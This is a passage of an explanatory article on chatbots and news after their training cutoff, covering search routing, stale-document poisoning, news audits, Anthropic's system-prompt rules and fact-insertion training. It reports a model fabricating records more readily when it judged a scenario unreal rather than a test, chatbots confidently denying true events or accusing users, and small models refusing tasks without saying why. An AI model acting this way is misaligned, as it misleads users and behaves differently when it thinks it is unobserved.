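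A model might also behave less carefully if it thinks nothing is real. An earlier study by Google DeepMind examined Gemini 3.1 Pro in invented situations that tempt a model to act unethically. In one, the model has to complete a clinic's patient records before an audit, but some data are missing and it could make them up. The researchers compared the model's behavior with how it described the situation in its reasoning.

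Gemini acted unethically less often than usual when it reasoned that the situation was a trap or a safety test, and more often when it reasoned that it was in a puzzle or a simulation. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reliably refused to act unethically in the same situations.

The study wasn't about dates, and the researchers say it doesn't prove that the model's view of the situation caused its behaviour. They also had few examples in the simulation category. But the date traces mostly describe simulations, fiction and tests of ability, which are closer to the kinds of reasoning that went with worse conduct. A model that takes today's date as proof of a simulation could therefore be less careful with a real company's files. No published experiment has given a model the same task with a believable date and with a doubtful one to see whether its conduct changes.

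### Newer and smaller models

The problem was present in Gemini 2.5 in April 2025 and persisted in the Gemini 3 family until at least June 2026, when Google DeepMind published its tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro had more date confusion than the models the researchers had trained on its answers.

There is little evidence on later versions. Gemini 3.7 Flash was among the five models that mistook real news for fabrications in Zhang and Stadie's tests, but that result is for the group as a whole and doesn't show that this model doubts the date in ordinary use. None of this work tested Gemini 3.5 or Gemini 4, and it is unclear whether they have the problem.

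A reader of Google DeepMind's post ran a quick test of two of Google's small open models, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. The reader, who gave no figures, found that both expressed some disbelief about the date, though not much more than Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B did. If the comparison holds up, doubts about the date aren't limited to Google's models, although the severe cases mostly involve Gemini.

Meta's small Llama models react to strange dates by refusing tasks. In the tests by Zahran and colleagues, only 6 of 25 refusals mentioned the date, the year or the cutoff, so users would often not have known what had gone wrong. One of the six included the claim that the model's knowledge "stopped in 1963". The refusals nearly disappeared when the dates were plausible, whereas Gemini 3 doubted a correct date.

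## When the model searches the web and when it does not

Gemini 3 stopped contradicting Karpathy about the date once he turned on its search tool. In most chatbots, the software rather than the user decides whether each question needs a search, a step called search routing. If it wrongly skips the search, the user gets an answer from old training data even though the news is already online.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

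Early on Saturday 3 January 2026, the United States attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. An Associated Press report by Garcia Cano and Toropin (2026), time-stamped 8:35 a.m. Eastern Time, already described the "large-scale strike" and the American announcement that Maduro had been flown out.

Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes WIRED's account of asking four chatbots, a little before 9 a.m., why the US had invaded Venezuela and captured Maduro. WIRED used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, since most people use those, and added Perplexity, a search service that advertises real-time answers. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and said Maduro was still in power. Perplexity also denied the capture, in a similarly scolding tone, and described Maduro as president "as of late 2025".

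In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes that Claude and Gemini didn't make this mistake. Both almost certainly searched the web, since the capture was only hours old.

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University, put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January. This time ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. In *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026), the Tow Center attributes the earlier wrong answer to search routing. The version of ChatGPT in WIRED's test had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. If old training data alone had caused the denial, ChatGPT would have repeated it on 5 January. The model needed to search because its training data were old, but it could have answered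 correctly if it had searched.

ChatGPT's answers had improved well before 5 January. Marcus found the problem gone a couple of hours after WIRED's test, and a Slashdot reader reported correct answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot that afternoon. Marcus suspects OpenAI had patched it. The routing might also depend on how much coverage an event is getting, or vary from one attempt to the next. A few informal queries aren't enough to show which explanation is right, or to rule out that ChatGPT did search that morning and found only old pages, although Claude and Gemini apparently found the news at about the same time.

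### Where a search can go wrong

After routing, a search has three more steps, and a mistake in any of them can produce an outdated answer. The first example in the table is the Tow Center's explanation of ChatGPT's reply, and the rest are invented.

| Step | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | The system answers from memory | ChatGPT denies the capture |
| Writing a query | The query contains the wrong year or an outdated assumption | The model searches for "Venezuela president 2025" |
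| Fetching pages | Old pages rank above new ones | The results begin with a profile of Maduro from 2024 |
| Reconciling the pages with memory | The right page is there, but the model follows another page or its memory | The results include a report of the capture, but the answer follows the profile |

### Why chatbots don't always search

Platforms don't search the web for every question because searching uses computing power and makes the user wait, according to Columbia Journalism Review. They use signals from the prompt and its context to decide when to search, and they don't disclose how this works. The decision can be part of the model's output. *Look It Up* (2025) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic have built their models to both decide when to search and write the query.

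A simple rule shows when a search is worth its cost. Let p be the chance that the answer from memory is wrong and a search would correct it, L the harm done by a wrong answer, and c the cost of a search, including the delay. A search is worthwhile when

pL > c.

If giving a wrong answer is ten times as bad as running a search, the system should search whenever p is above 10%. In the earlier estimates, a minister had a 12% chance of having left office half a year after the cutoff, so a question about who holds the post would justify a search. A rare event with a 0.2% chance would not justify one without a user's report, but such a report raised the probability to 91%, so the system should search. If the model assumed that almost no time had passed since its training, the same report raised the probability to only 5%, and the system would answer from memory.

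A system that judges a claim by how surprising it is can fail to search for the news it most needs to look up. A developer can compensate by treating wrong answers as more harmful. If a wrong answer were counted as 100 times as bad as doing a search, the threshold for searching would fall to 1%, and even the model with the wrong date would search.

Models differ widely in how often they search. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave four models the same 1,000 prompts, taken from real conversations. Other language models scored the answers for factual accuracy on a scale up to 5. For prompts that had led to a search, they also scored a second answer produced with search turned off.

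| Model | Prompts searched, of 1,000 | Accuracy with search | Same prompts, search off | Accuracy on prompts not searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 3.50 | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 584 | 3.13 | 2.50 | 3.85 |
| Grok-4.3 | 766 | 3.81 | 3.30 | 4.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.29 | 3.41 | 4.36 |

Claude searched almost six times as often as GPT-5.3-chat, but its answers were slightly less accurate with search than without it. These accuracy scores are rough, because the automatic scores came within one point of human ones only 67–77% of the time.

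Amani and colleagues conclude from the last column that models are good at recognising when they don't need to search. But those prompts may have been easier, and the researchers didn't check whether a search would have improved the answers. A high average could also hide a few serious mistakes, such as denying that a major news event happened.

To test how much developers' instructions affect searching, the researchers swapped the search instructions of two OpenAI models. With its own instructions, o4-mini searched the web on 634 of the prompts, and with GPT-5.3-chat's it searched on 478. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 with its own instructions and 169 with o4-mini's. The instructions made a difference, but o4-mini searched far more than GPT-5.3-chat with either set, so the model's training seems to matter more.

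These tests used the developer interface, so the consumer chatbots may behave differently. Amani and colleagues also collected 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users. In these, ChatGPT searched in about 6% of its replies and Claude in under 3%, the reverse of their order in the tests. The users and questions differed, so this doesn't show which chatbot searches more readily. Searching became more common over time on all four platforms.

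Perplexity explained its error differently. Its spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told WIRED that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". Columbia Journalism Review takes this to mean that the system used less computing power on the question and may have answered from outdated data. If so, a filter meant to catch abuse flagged a true report because of its wording or context.

### Expected behaviour or a product defect

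WIRED called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for tools whose knowledge ends at a cutoff. Marcus told the magazine that pure language models are "inevitably stuck in the past". Some Slashdot readers agreed, arguing that chatbots weren't designed to report breaking news. Their point is useful to a user who can't tell whether a chatbot has searched the web.

The Tow Center objects to making users responsible for whether a model searches the web, because they can't see or control the signals that determine whether it does. Perplexity promises content from the web "in real time", and OpenAI says ChatGPT will choose to search based on the question. The Tow Center argues that if a company advertises search as a way to keep answers current, failing to use it for a straightforward question about current events is "a product defect".

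The two descriptions are partly compatible, because a defect can be predictable, but the Tow Center has the better argument about the cause of the error. WIRED is right that a language model without search would not have known about the capture. But the products WIRED tested could search, and ChatGPT's correct answer on 5 January shows that its old training data didn't prevent it from reporting the news.

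It is less clear how badly each company broke its promise. Perplexity promised current information for every question, but OpenAI promised only that ChatGPT would choose when to search, which allows for some wrong choices. Still, few questions call for a search more clearly than one about the capture of a president. Even without searching, ChatGPT could have avoided a false denial by telling the user that its information ended in September 2024.

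### Queries and results

When a system searches the web, the model turns the user's message into short queries. In the donated conversations, nearly 80% of the prompts were longer than 20 words, but almost all the queries were shorter than 15 words. ChatGPT sent about three queries per prompt on average, and Grok sent between four and five. Later queries tended to be more specific, with exact dates, places and names that often came from earlier results.

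This lets a model correct a bad start, but it also lets a mistake about the date spread. A model that infers the year from its training data may put the wrong year in its query and get back pages from that year. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) lists a wrong date in the query as one cause of failure that arises before the search runs.

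The search engine also has a large influence. ChatGPT received an average of 14 pages per query, Claude and Grok about 9, and DeepSeek 5. Reddit and YouTube were the most common sources in ChatGPT's and Grok's results, but Amani and colleagues found neither site in Claude's. Two chatbots can therefore search for the same event at the same time and get different evidence. When a search returns few results, they are also more likely to all be old.

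### When the right page isn't enough

To find out which step causes the most errors, Hu and colleagues tested 13 models on 144 questions about changing facts, with and without search. GPT-5.4 answered 48.6% correctly from memory and 70.1% with search. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 34.0% to 64.6%, but the open model Gemma 4 31B improved only from 15.3% to 17.4%. These scores are lower than ordinary users would see, because the question writers revised the hardest questions until leading models failed them.

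For each wrong answer, the researchers checked whether the search had found the necessary information. They then gave the model only the pages with the right answer. If it answered correctly, they added the other search results and asked again. If it then failed, the other pages had distracted it.

For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two best performers, this kind of distraction was the main problem. The models often had all the information they needed but followed a page that conflicted with the right one. Better search engines would therefore fix only some of the errors. They do still matter, since GPT-5.4 did substantially worse with outside search tools than with its own.

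The researchers then tested which pages were most misleading. GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, answered 70.8% of the questions correctly when it received only the right pages. Adding outdated pages reduced this to 64.6%. With a mixture of outdated pages and pages that answered a slightly different question, it scored 55.6%. Adding false pages, some of them old reports with a new date, lowered the score to 43.1%, and hiding the web addresses reduced it further to 34.0%.

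Dates help a model reject outdated pages as long as a newer, correct page is present. But a model that trusts whichever page is newest will be wrong when that page is about something else or has a false date. Hu and colleagues found that the models they tested relied heavily on dates. Swapping the dates of correct and outdated pages without changing the text lowered accuracy by 7.3 percentage points.

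An answer based on a search can still include outdated facts from the model's memory. Amani and colleagues split answers into single claims and checked each one against the pages from the search. At least 15% of the claims had no support there and probably came from the model's training. In ChatGPT's answers, such claims scored 2.84 for accuracy, compared with 3.47 for claims that the nearest citation supported. For example, a chatbot could correctly report Maduro's capture from a news page, then describe the rest of the Venezuelan government as it was in 2024.

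### Outdated pages that overturn correct answers

A search can also make a model's answer worse. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) studied what happens when a model knows the current answer but receives an outdated document. They collected 317 cases in which official guidance or rules had changed (87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms). For example, doctors used to prescribe beta-blockers routinely after certain heart attacks, but newer guidance has withdrawn or narrowed that advice.

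The researchers first asked each question without a document. If the model gave the current answer, they asked again with one short, outdated document in the prompt. The poisoning rate is the share of correct answers that became wrong.

When the prompt gave only the document's year and contents, the poisoning rate was 30% for a Llama model and 37% for a Qwen model. When it also told the model to follow the document over its prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Because the higher rates partly reflect the models following that instruction, the lower rates are a better guide to an ordinary search, although they come from only 53 questions for Llama and 51 for Qwen.

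When four open models were instructed to follow the document, their rates ranged from 17% to 91% depending on the subject, and software questions were the least affected. Larger models were not consistently more resistant. Even GPT-5.5, which answered at least 92% of the questions correctly on its own, gave up 74 of 83 correct medical answers after receiving a single outdated document.

The models followed up-to-date documents in 97–100% of trials but had difficulty recognising when a document no longer applied. To test this directly, the researchers took 50 of the cases and changed the date of the question while keeping the old document the same, so that its advice was still in force in one version and had been withdrawn in the other.

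The dates alone did little to change the models' answers. When the prompt gave the date the old advice had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the right answer in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47, or in all 50 if the information was in a table. So the larger models could apply an expiry date but rarely inferred that a document had expired. Web pages seldom state an expiry date, and a profile of Maduro from 2024 couldn't have stated when he would lose power.

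Hu and colleagues found that outdated pages did much less damage, lowering GPT-5.4-mini's score by only about 6 points. This is probably because their models also received the right page and could compare the two, whereas Ahmed and colleagues supplied only the old one. The worst case is therefore a search that returns only old pages, which is most likely soon after an event or when few people write about it. The old pages then seem to confirm what the model learned in training. Perplexity's phrase "as of late 2025" would fit such an error, though it doesn't prove one.

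Ranking newer documents higher helps somewhat. Ahmed and colleagues tested a method that does this on sets of one current and two outdated documents. It reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate but helped little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push the outdated documents to the top.

### Audits of news answers

Journalists and fact-checkers have tested chatbots on much more news than the Maduro story, but most of their results count outdated information together with other errors. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages.

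According to EBU (2025), 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Poor sourcing was the most common, at 31%, while 20% of the answers had major accuracy problems, which include invented details as well as outdated information. Outdated information must therefore affect fewer than half of the answers with significant problems, and probably far fewer. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* gives an example of an outdated answer, in which ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope months after his death.

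In a 2026 study, the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 news questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). That figure counts outdated facts and invented ones together.

Other audits measure how often chatbots repeat false claims. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote a neutral question and a leading one about each. In July 2026, they put these 30 questions to six chatbots with web access. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. They left false stories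 unchallenged less often than the first page of results from an ordinary search engine did.

One leading question in NPR's test was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had actually shelled. WIRED's question about Maduro has the same form, but its premise was true. A chatbot that rejected every surprising premise would do well in NPR's test but would wrongly deny that Maduro was captured. NPR's results show that chatbots have become fairly good at rejecting false stories, at least when fact-checks are available online, but not how often they reject true ones. Google also objected that such questions are rare in normal use.

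Web search seems to have increased both correct and incorrect answers. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* summarises an earlier NewsGuard audit. Between August 2024 and August 2025, as chatbots gained access to the live web, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, and the share they answered by repeating a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. The Decoder notes that debunking improved as well, with an implied rise from about 51% to 65%. Answering more often doesn't fully explain the increase in false claims, because their share among answered questions also rose, from 26% to 35%.

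The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported in August that several models had given it misinformation about fake content and false claims circulating online. Some did so even after Full Fact had published an article on the subject. These errors are mostly false acceptances, and old training data can't fully explain them if a correction was available on the web.

Full Fact has since started to assess outdated information separately. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and examined the answers to 22 of them. One of the five criteria, timeliness, covers whether an answer is current and whether it allows for the possibility that the model's knowledge is out of date. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive political questions. But chatbots sometimes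 presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Asking the same questions daily can also reveal inconsistencies like those in ChatGPT's answers about Maduro, which a single round would miss.

### Whether denials have become rarer

None of these audits tracks how often chatbots deny true recent events, so there is no direct measure of whether such denials have become rarer. The EBU found improvements since an earlier BBC study, but it warns that the two sets of results aren't directly comparable, and neither study counted denials separately.

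Indirect evidence suggests that denials of major news have become less common in chatbots with search. Amani and colleagues found that searching had increased on every platform they studied, and a model that finds several reports of an event should be much less likely to deny it. But GPT-5.3-chat, released in March 2026, still searched the web on only 14% of the test prompts. Howling Infinite's undated blog post *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* describes a conversation in which ChatGPT eventually acknowledged that Sanae Takaichi had come to power in Japan but still wouldn't acknowledge Maduro's fall.

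There is less reason to expect an improvement for minor news. A local resignation may produce only one or two short articles, which a search engine can easily rank below years of older pages. If OpenAI did patch ChatGPT's answer about Maduro within hours, it was responding to one of the biggest stories of the year, and no company will do that when a town councillor resigns.

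## Instructions and training meant to improve the replies

Even a chatbot with a good search engine will sometimes skip a search or find only old pages, and users can switch search off. Developers therefore also try to improve what a model says when it can't check a claim. They can write rules into the system prompt, which take effect at once, or train the model further, which takes longer but can also give it new facts.

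### Anthropic's rules since 2024

Anthropic publishes dated system prompts for its Claude chat applications, so outsiders can follow how its rules have changed. Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) goes back to July 2024, and newer prompts have their own pages.

| Date of prompt | Model | Rule for events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 12 July 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No specific rule |
| 9 September 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Never call them unverified or rumours; state the cutoff |
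| 22 October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Never imply that they are inaccurate or only alleged; admit to not knowing |
| 17 February 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Avoid agreeing with or denying claims; suggest a web search |
| 1 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | Neither confirm nor deny claims that it can't verify without a search |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 | The same |

The first of these prompts gave the model the current date and its cutoff, but no advice about users who mention newer events. Two months later, Anthropic banned the word "rumors", probably because its model had been using it for such events. A model that calls a report a rumour is making a claim about news coverage that isn't in its training data, even though the word may sound careful. Newspapers may have confirmed the story by the time of the conversation.

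The October prompt came two weeks before the US presidential election and uses elections as its example. It also limits caveats to one sentence per response, including caveats about gaps in the model's knowledge.

A later prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet let the model discuss an event "as presented" and ask the user about it, without ever confirming or denying that it had happened and without repeating its cutoff date. Such replies are friendlier, but a user can easily mistake them for agreement. If Voss, the minister in the earlier example, had only threatened to resign, a model that asked what her resignation meant for the rail line would leave the user more convinced that she had resigned.

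Anthropic also had to account for training text's thin coverage of the last weeks before a cutoff. Another Haiku 3.5 prompt, which must date from 2025 or later because it mentions Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gives a cutoff at the start of December 2024. In it, Anthropic told the model to answer questions about Donald Trump's election and the 2024 World Series, both only weeks old at the cutoff, but to warn that its information might be limited. The 2026 prompts instead give a single "reliable knowledge cutoff", which is simpler but implies that the model's knowledge ends on one day.

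The February 2026 prompt for Sonnet 4.6 has about 250 words on the cutoff. When asked about current officeholders, for example, the model should give its latest information, add that this may be out of date and direct the user to web search. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), the November revision, gives much the same rules in about 140 words. It also warns that users can switch models in the middle of a conversation, so an earlier message giving a different cutoff may be correct. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic adds that the model should admit when it has no real basis for a name, figure or other fact "rather than guessing".

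### A line about the president

General rules weren't always enough, so Anthropic sometimes put the missing fact in the prompt. In February 2026, the prompt for Opus 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the current president and had taken office on 20 January 2025. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) explains that the model would otherwise have denied that Trump was president, because of its training cutoff and because its training data covered his false claim to have won the 2020 election.

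When false claims are common, a similar true claim is harder to believe, as in the worked example with Bayes' theorem. After the 2020 election, many pages on the web falsely claimed that Trump had won, so the true claim that he won in 2024 looked like another false one. A model would more easily accept an ordinary change of president, with no such history of false claims.

Anthropic dropped the line from the Opus 4.7 prompt in April, which Willison attributes to the model's newer cutoff of January 2026. The prompt for Sonnet 4.6, published only twelve days after the one for Opus 4.6, doesn't contain the line either. Developers can remove a fact like this from a prompt once the training data cover the event well.

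### The notice about Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The notice in the Opus 5 prompt is a more elaborate fix of the same kind. It covers the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which began on 12 June 2026, three days after their release. The US Department of Commerce lifted its export controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

The notice includes these dates and a link to the company's statement. Anthropic instructs the model to confirm the events "accurately and matter-of-factly" and to keep personal opinions about the export controls out of its answer. Willison (2026), who quoted the notice in August, says it is meant to prevent incorrect answers about the controls.

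The notice ends with a warning that things may have changed since Anthropic wrote it. The model should search for newer information if it can, and otherwise suggest Anthropic's website. This is sensible, because a notice in a prompt goes out of date like any other document, and models rarely infer that a document has expired. Anthropic was lucky that the suspension ended before it released Opus 5 on 23 July, because a notice written on 13 June would have been wrong by 1 July.

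The Opus 5 prompt still contained the notice on 9 November, but the Opus 4.7 prompt of the same date didn't, although that model's cutoff is four months earlier. If a user mentions the suspension, Opus 5 should therefore confirm it plainly, while Opus 4.7 should follow the general rule and neither confirm nor deny it unless it searches.

Anthropic can't do this for all news. If a developer wrote a notice of about 140 words, the length of this one, for each of twenty stories a day, six months of news would come to roughly half a million words, and the model would have to process them all even when a request had nothing to do with the news. The developer would also have to choose the stories, decide how to describe them, and check and update every notice. A company can do this for its own products, where it knows the facts first-hand and expects many questions. For everything else, it makes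 more sense to fetch the news when a user asks about it.

### Searching first

An unofficial page, *Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), compares what it describes as leaked prompts from March and April 2026. The April version adds a section called "search_first", which requires the model to search before answering any factual question about the present-day world, such as the price of a product or the leader of a country. Under this section, the model's confidence is "not an excuse to skip search".

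That last instruction addresses a weakness in search routing, because a model that misjudges the date will underestimate how likely its memory is to be wrong. If the model has to search for every question about the present, it will search even when its estimate is wrong. Some of these searches will be unnecessary, but they do less harm than telling a user that real news didn't happen.

The section is missing from the Opus 4.7 prompt that Anthropic published on 16 April. The leaked copy could still be accurate because, as Willison points out, Anthropic leaves the descriptions of the model's tools out of its published prompts. In September, Willison (2026) reported in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* on asking Fable 5.1 about an instruction that wasn't in its published prompt. The model's reply described separate blocks of text after the core prompt,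 including one with guidelines for web search. A model's description of its own prompt isn't always reliable, but this one fits the leaked copy.

In the published prompt, Anthropic more mildly advises Opus 4.7 to use a tool such as search to find missing information before asking the user for it, and to search again if the first results aren't relevant. A second search could help when the first returns only old pages.

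In tests by Amani and colleagues, training seemed to matter more than search instructions. They didn't test wording as strict as "search_first", so it is hard to predict how much a forceful instruction would achieve.

### Neither confirming nor denying

The rule in the current prompts applies to claims the model can't verify without a search. Its effect depends on whether the claim is true and whether search is available, so there are four cases for the story about Voss.

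| | Search available | No search |
|---|---|---|
| **Voss resigned** | The model finds the news and confirms it | The model can't tell, so a user who is right gets no confirmation |
| **Voss only threatened to resign** | The model finds that she is still in office and corrects the user | The model gives the same reply, and the user stays mistaken |

With search, the rule should hardly matter, because the model can look up the claim and say whether it is true. But as worded, the rule also allows a model that has search to give a neutral reply without using it, even though it could have found the answer in a few seconds. The rule works much better with an instruction to search first.

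If Voss is still in office, the right reply depends on what a search finds. If it finds a statement from her ministry that she is staying, the model can correct the user. If it finds only a government page from the spring that lists her as minister, that is almost no evidence that she still is, since the page would look the same if she had resigned last week. The model should then stay neutral even though it has searched.

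Without search, the model has to give the same reply whether or not Voss resigned, because its input is the same either way. In the earlier example of a hundred users, ninety of whom are right, a model following the rule doesn't wrongly deny or accept any claims, but it also doesn't confirm the claim for the ninety or correct the other ten.

Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong verdict is than no verdict. Let w be the ratio of the two harms, and q the chance that the claim is true. Confirming the claim does less harm on average than staying neutral if

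(1 − q)w < 1.

For the hundred users, q is 90%, so the neutral reply is better if a wrong verdict is more than ten times as bad as no verdict. That could be true of a drug recall. The case for a neutral reply is weaker for an ordinary resignation. With the earlier illustrative figures, a report that a minister has left office is about 99.85% likely to be true half a year after the cutoff, so a wrong verdict would have to be more than 600 times as bad as no verdict to justify a neutral reply. By this standard, the rule is much too cautious about routine political news.

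The best defence of the rule is that models can't be trusted to estimate q. With the wrong assumptions about the date and about users, a model would put the probability of the same resignation at 3% instead of 99.85%. If it were allowed to judge claims by plausibility, it would then confidently deny true news. A neutral reply is equally safe whether the estimate is good or bad. Many of the failures described so far, from Karpathy's argument with Gemini 3 to the denial of Maduro's capture, came from confident wrong answers, and a neutral reply would have avoided them.

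The main objection is that a neutral reply can sound evasive. People know the phrase "neither confirm nor deny" from officials who have the answer and won't give it. A user who has just read about the resignation may think the model is avoiding politics or doubts the story. The user also gets no help if the model says nothing more.

Much of this depends on how the model carries out the rule. In the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic also tells the model to admit when it can't know and to suggest a search, so a reply that follows all the instructions explains its neutrality and offers a way to settle the question, which keeps it from being evasive. But Anthropic also asks for brief disclaimers and wants the cutoff mentioned only when it is relevant, which it nearly always is when a user reports recent news. A model that applied those two instructions too eagerly could leave out the explanation and only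 decline to give a verdict.

The rule also allows a model to answer conditionally, such as by saying who takes over rail decisions if Voss has resigned. Anthropic could reduce the risk of evasive replies by explicitly asking for conditional answers. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompt came close to asking for them by letting the model discuss events as the user presented them, but it didn't require the model to explain that it was taking the user's word for them.

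Anthropic doesn't publish test results with its prompts, so it is unclear how reliably the models follow them. The closest evidence is Kim and colleagues' test with scientific references, in which Sonnet 4.6 applied a similar instruction fairly selectively but Qwen3-235B answered "uncertain" to nearly everything. A prompt that works for one model may therefore be useless for another.

### Rules about tone

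Anthropic's prompts also contain general rules about how to treat users, which apply to conversations about news. Anthropic tells Opus 4.7 to avoid "negative or condescending assumptions" about people's abilities and judgment. It tells Fable 5.1 not to speculate about a user's mental state or motives, which ought to rule out accusations like the ones Gemini 3 made against Karpathy. It also discourages Opus 5 from quoting or paraphrasing a user's message, because this can seem rude. A phrase such as "you say that Voss has resigned" can easily sound like doubt.

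One of Anthropic's safety rules could work against these measures. If a user shows signs of losing touch with reality, the model should avoid reinforcing the user's beliefs and share its concerns. A model with old training data might mistake a report that American forces have captured the president of Venezuela for such a sign. Anthropic adds that "reasonable disagreements" between the user and the model don't count as detachment from reality. But this protects the user only if the model judges the disagreement to be reasonable, and it would judge astonishing news using the same outdated knowledge. Anthropic could remove the doubt by stating that a surprising report about a period after the training cutoff is not a sign of losing touch with reality.

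According to Willison, Anthropic is the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its user-facing chat systems, so a full comparison with its competitors is difficult. Google's suggested lines for developers, quoted earlier, include the year and Gemini's cutoff, the two facts the model needs to notice a gap. Unlike Anthropic's rule, they don't cover what to do when a user reports something from that gap. This matters for Gemini in particular because it has sometimes treated true reports as fiction even when it had the correct date.

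### Training new facts into a model

A prompt can tell a model how to handle missing knowledge, but it can't supply that knowledge, apart from a few notices. In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) tried to teach small models new facts while also training them to admit what they still didn't know.

Such experiments need facts that a model can't already have learned. Real news is suitable only for a short time, because developers soon include it in the training data of the next models. Researchers have also used altered facts, for example that the United Kingdom is in Oceania, but these conflict with much else that the model has learned, such as Britain's place in European football.

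Zheng and colleagues used language models to draft 41 linked sets of fictional events from 2030 to 2035, including disasters, a British election and a football World Cup. In one, Typhoon Kael hits Japan with winds of 130 knots and causes floods in Okinawa. People then checked the events for consistency, making sure, for example, that a storm's severity matched its wind speed and that no two disasters struck the same place at once. They edited about 35% of the people, places and other entities. Building the whole collection took about 350 hours.

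The training method, called SYNAPSE, has two stages. In the first, GPT-4.1 writes news articles about the events, and the model learns to predict their text, much as in pre-training. In the second, the model trains on pairs of answers to the same question, one preferred and one rejected.

For a question about which country Typhoon Kael hit, the preferred answer would work through the facts and end with Japan. A rejected answer might name another country or say that the model doesn't know about the storm. If the question is about something that existed before the update, such as the leader of a British party after the invented election, the rejected answer can also be the old leader's name. Other pairs use questions about details that no article contains, such as the exact temperature during a hurricane. In the preferred answer to these, the model says it doesn't know, while in the rejected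 one it makes up a figure.

So whether a model should admit ignorance in a given pair depends on whether the training text contained the fact. A model that learned only to admit ignorance more often, or less often, would do badly on half of these pairs.

The second stage uses a standard technique called direct preference optimization, which compares the model with a fixed copy of itself from before this stage. Let r₊ be the probability that the model gives the preferred answer divided by the probability that the copy gives it, and r₋ the same ratio for the rejected answer. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

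−log(1 / (1 + e^(−m))), where m = β(log r₊ − log r₋).

The constant β, set to 0.1 here, controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in the model. At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so both ratios are 1, m is 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, m rises to about 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63. Zheng and colleagues also add a small term that directly rewards predicting the preferred answer, which helps keep the model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

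The researchers inserted 542 facts into three small open models and compared SYNAPSE with methods that put the facts in the prompt. The first two columns of figures show the share of correct answers about the invented events. The last two show how often the models correctly declined to answer 258 unanswerable questions, some about events after 2035.

| Model | Correct, facts in prompt | Correct, SYNAPSE | Declined correctly, before | Declined correctly, after |
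|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 73.7% | 81.0% | 83.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 57.7% | 64.9% | 77.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 53.7% | 79.1% | 66.7% | 74.8% |

SYNAPSE beat the prompting methods by about 14 percentage points on average, but most of the gain came from questions about the consequences of an event. On questions about a single fact, the prompting methods were right 91% of the time, slightly ahead of SYNAPSE, which often got exact numbers such as wind speeds wrong. Many questions about news are about a single fact, such as who the transport minister is, and for those a search that gives the model the right page is still better than training. Llama did best overall when it had both the training and ten retrieved facts, answering about 80% of questions correctly.

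This result looks more encouraging than that of O'Neill and colleagues, whose model forgot much of what it had learned as new facts arrived one after another. The difference may be that Zheng and colleagues inserted all their facts in one batch. They didn't test repeated updates, which daily news would require. Accuracy also fell as the number of facts grew, and with 150 facts, Llama got 86% right.

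Time is another obstacle. For 542 facts, writing the training text took about 18 hours and training took another eight on two H100s, which are high-end AI chips. The method could keep a small model informed about a few dozen major events, but not about everything users might mention. The researchers estimate that 20 to 50 facts per event would be enough. The articles were also written for the purpose and consistent with one another, while real coverage contains mistakes and contradictions that someone would have to resolve first.

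### Training a model to admit ignorance

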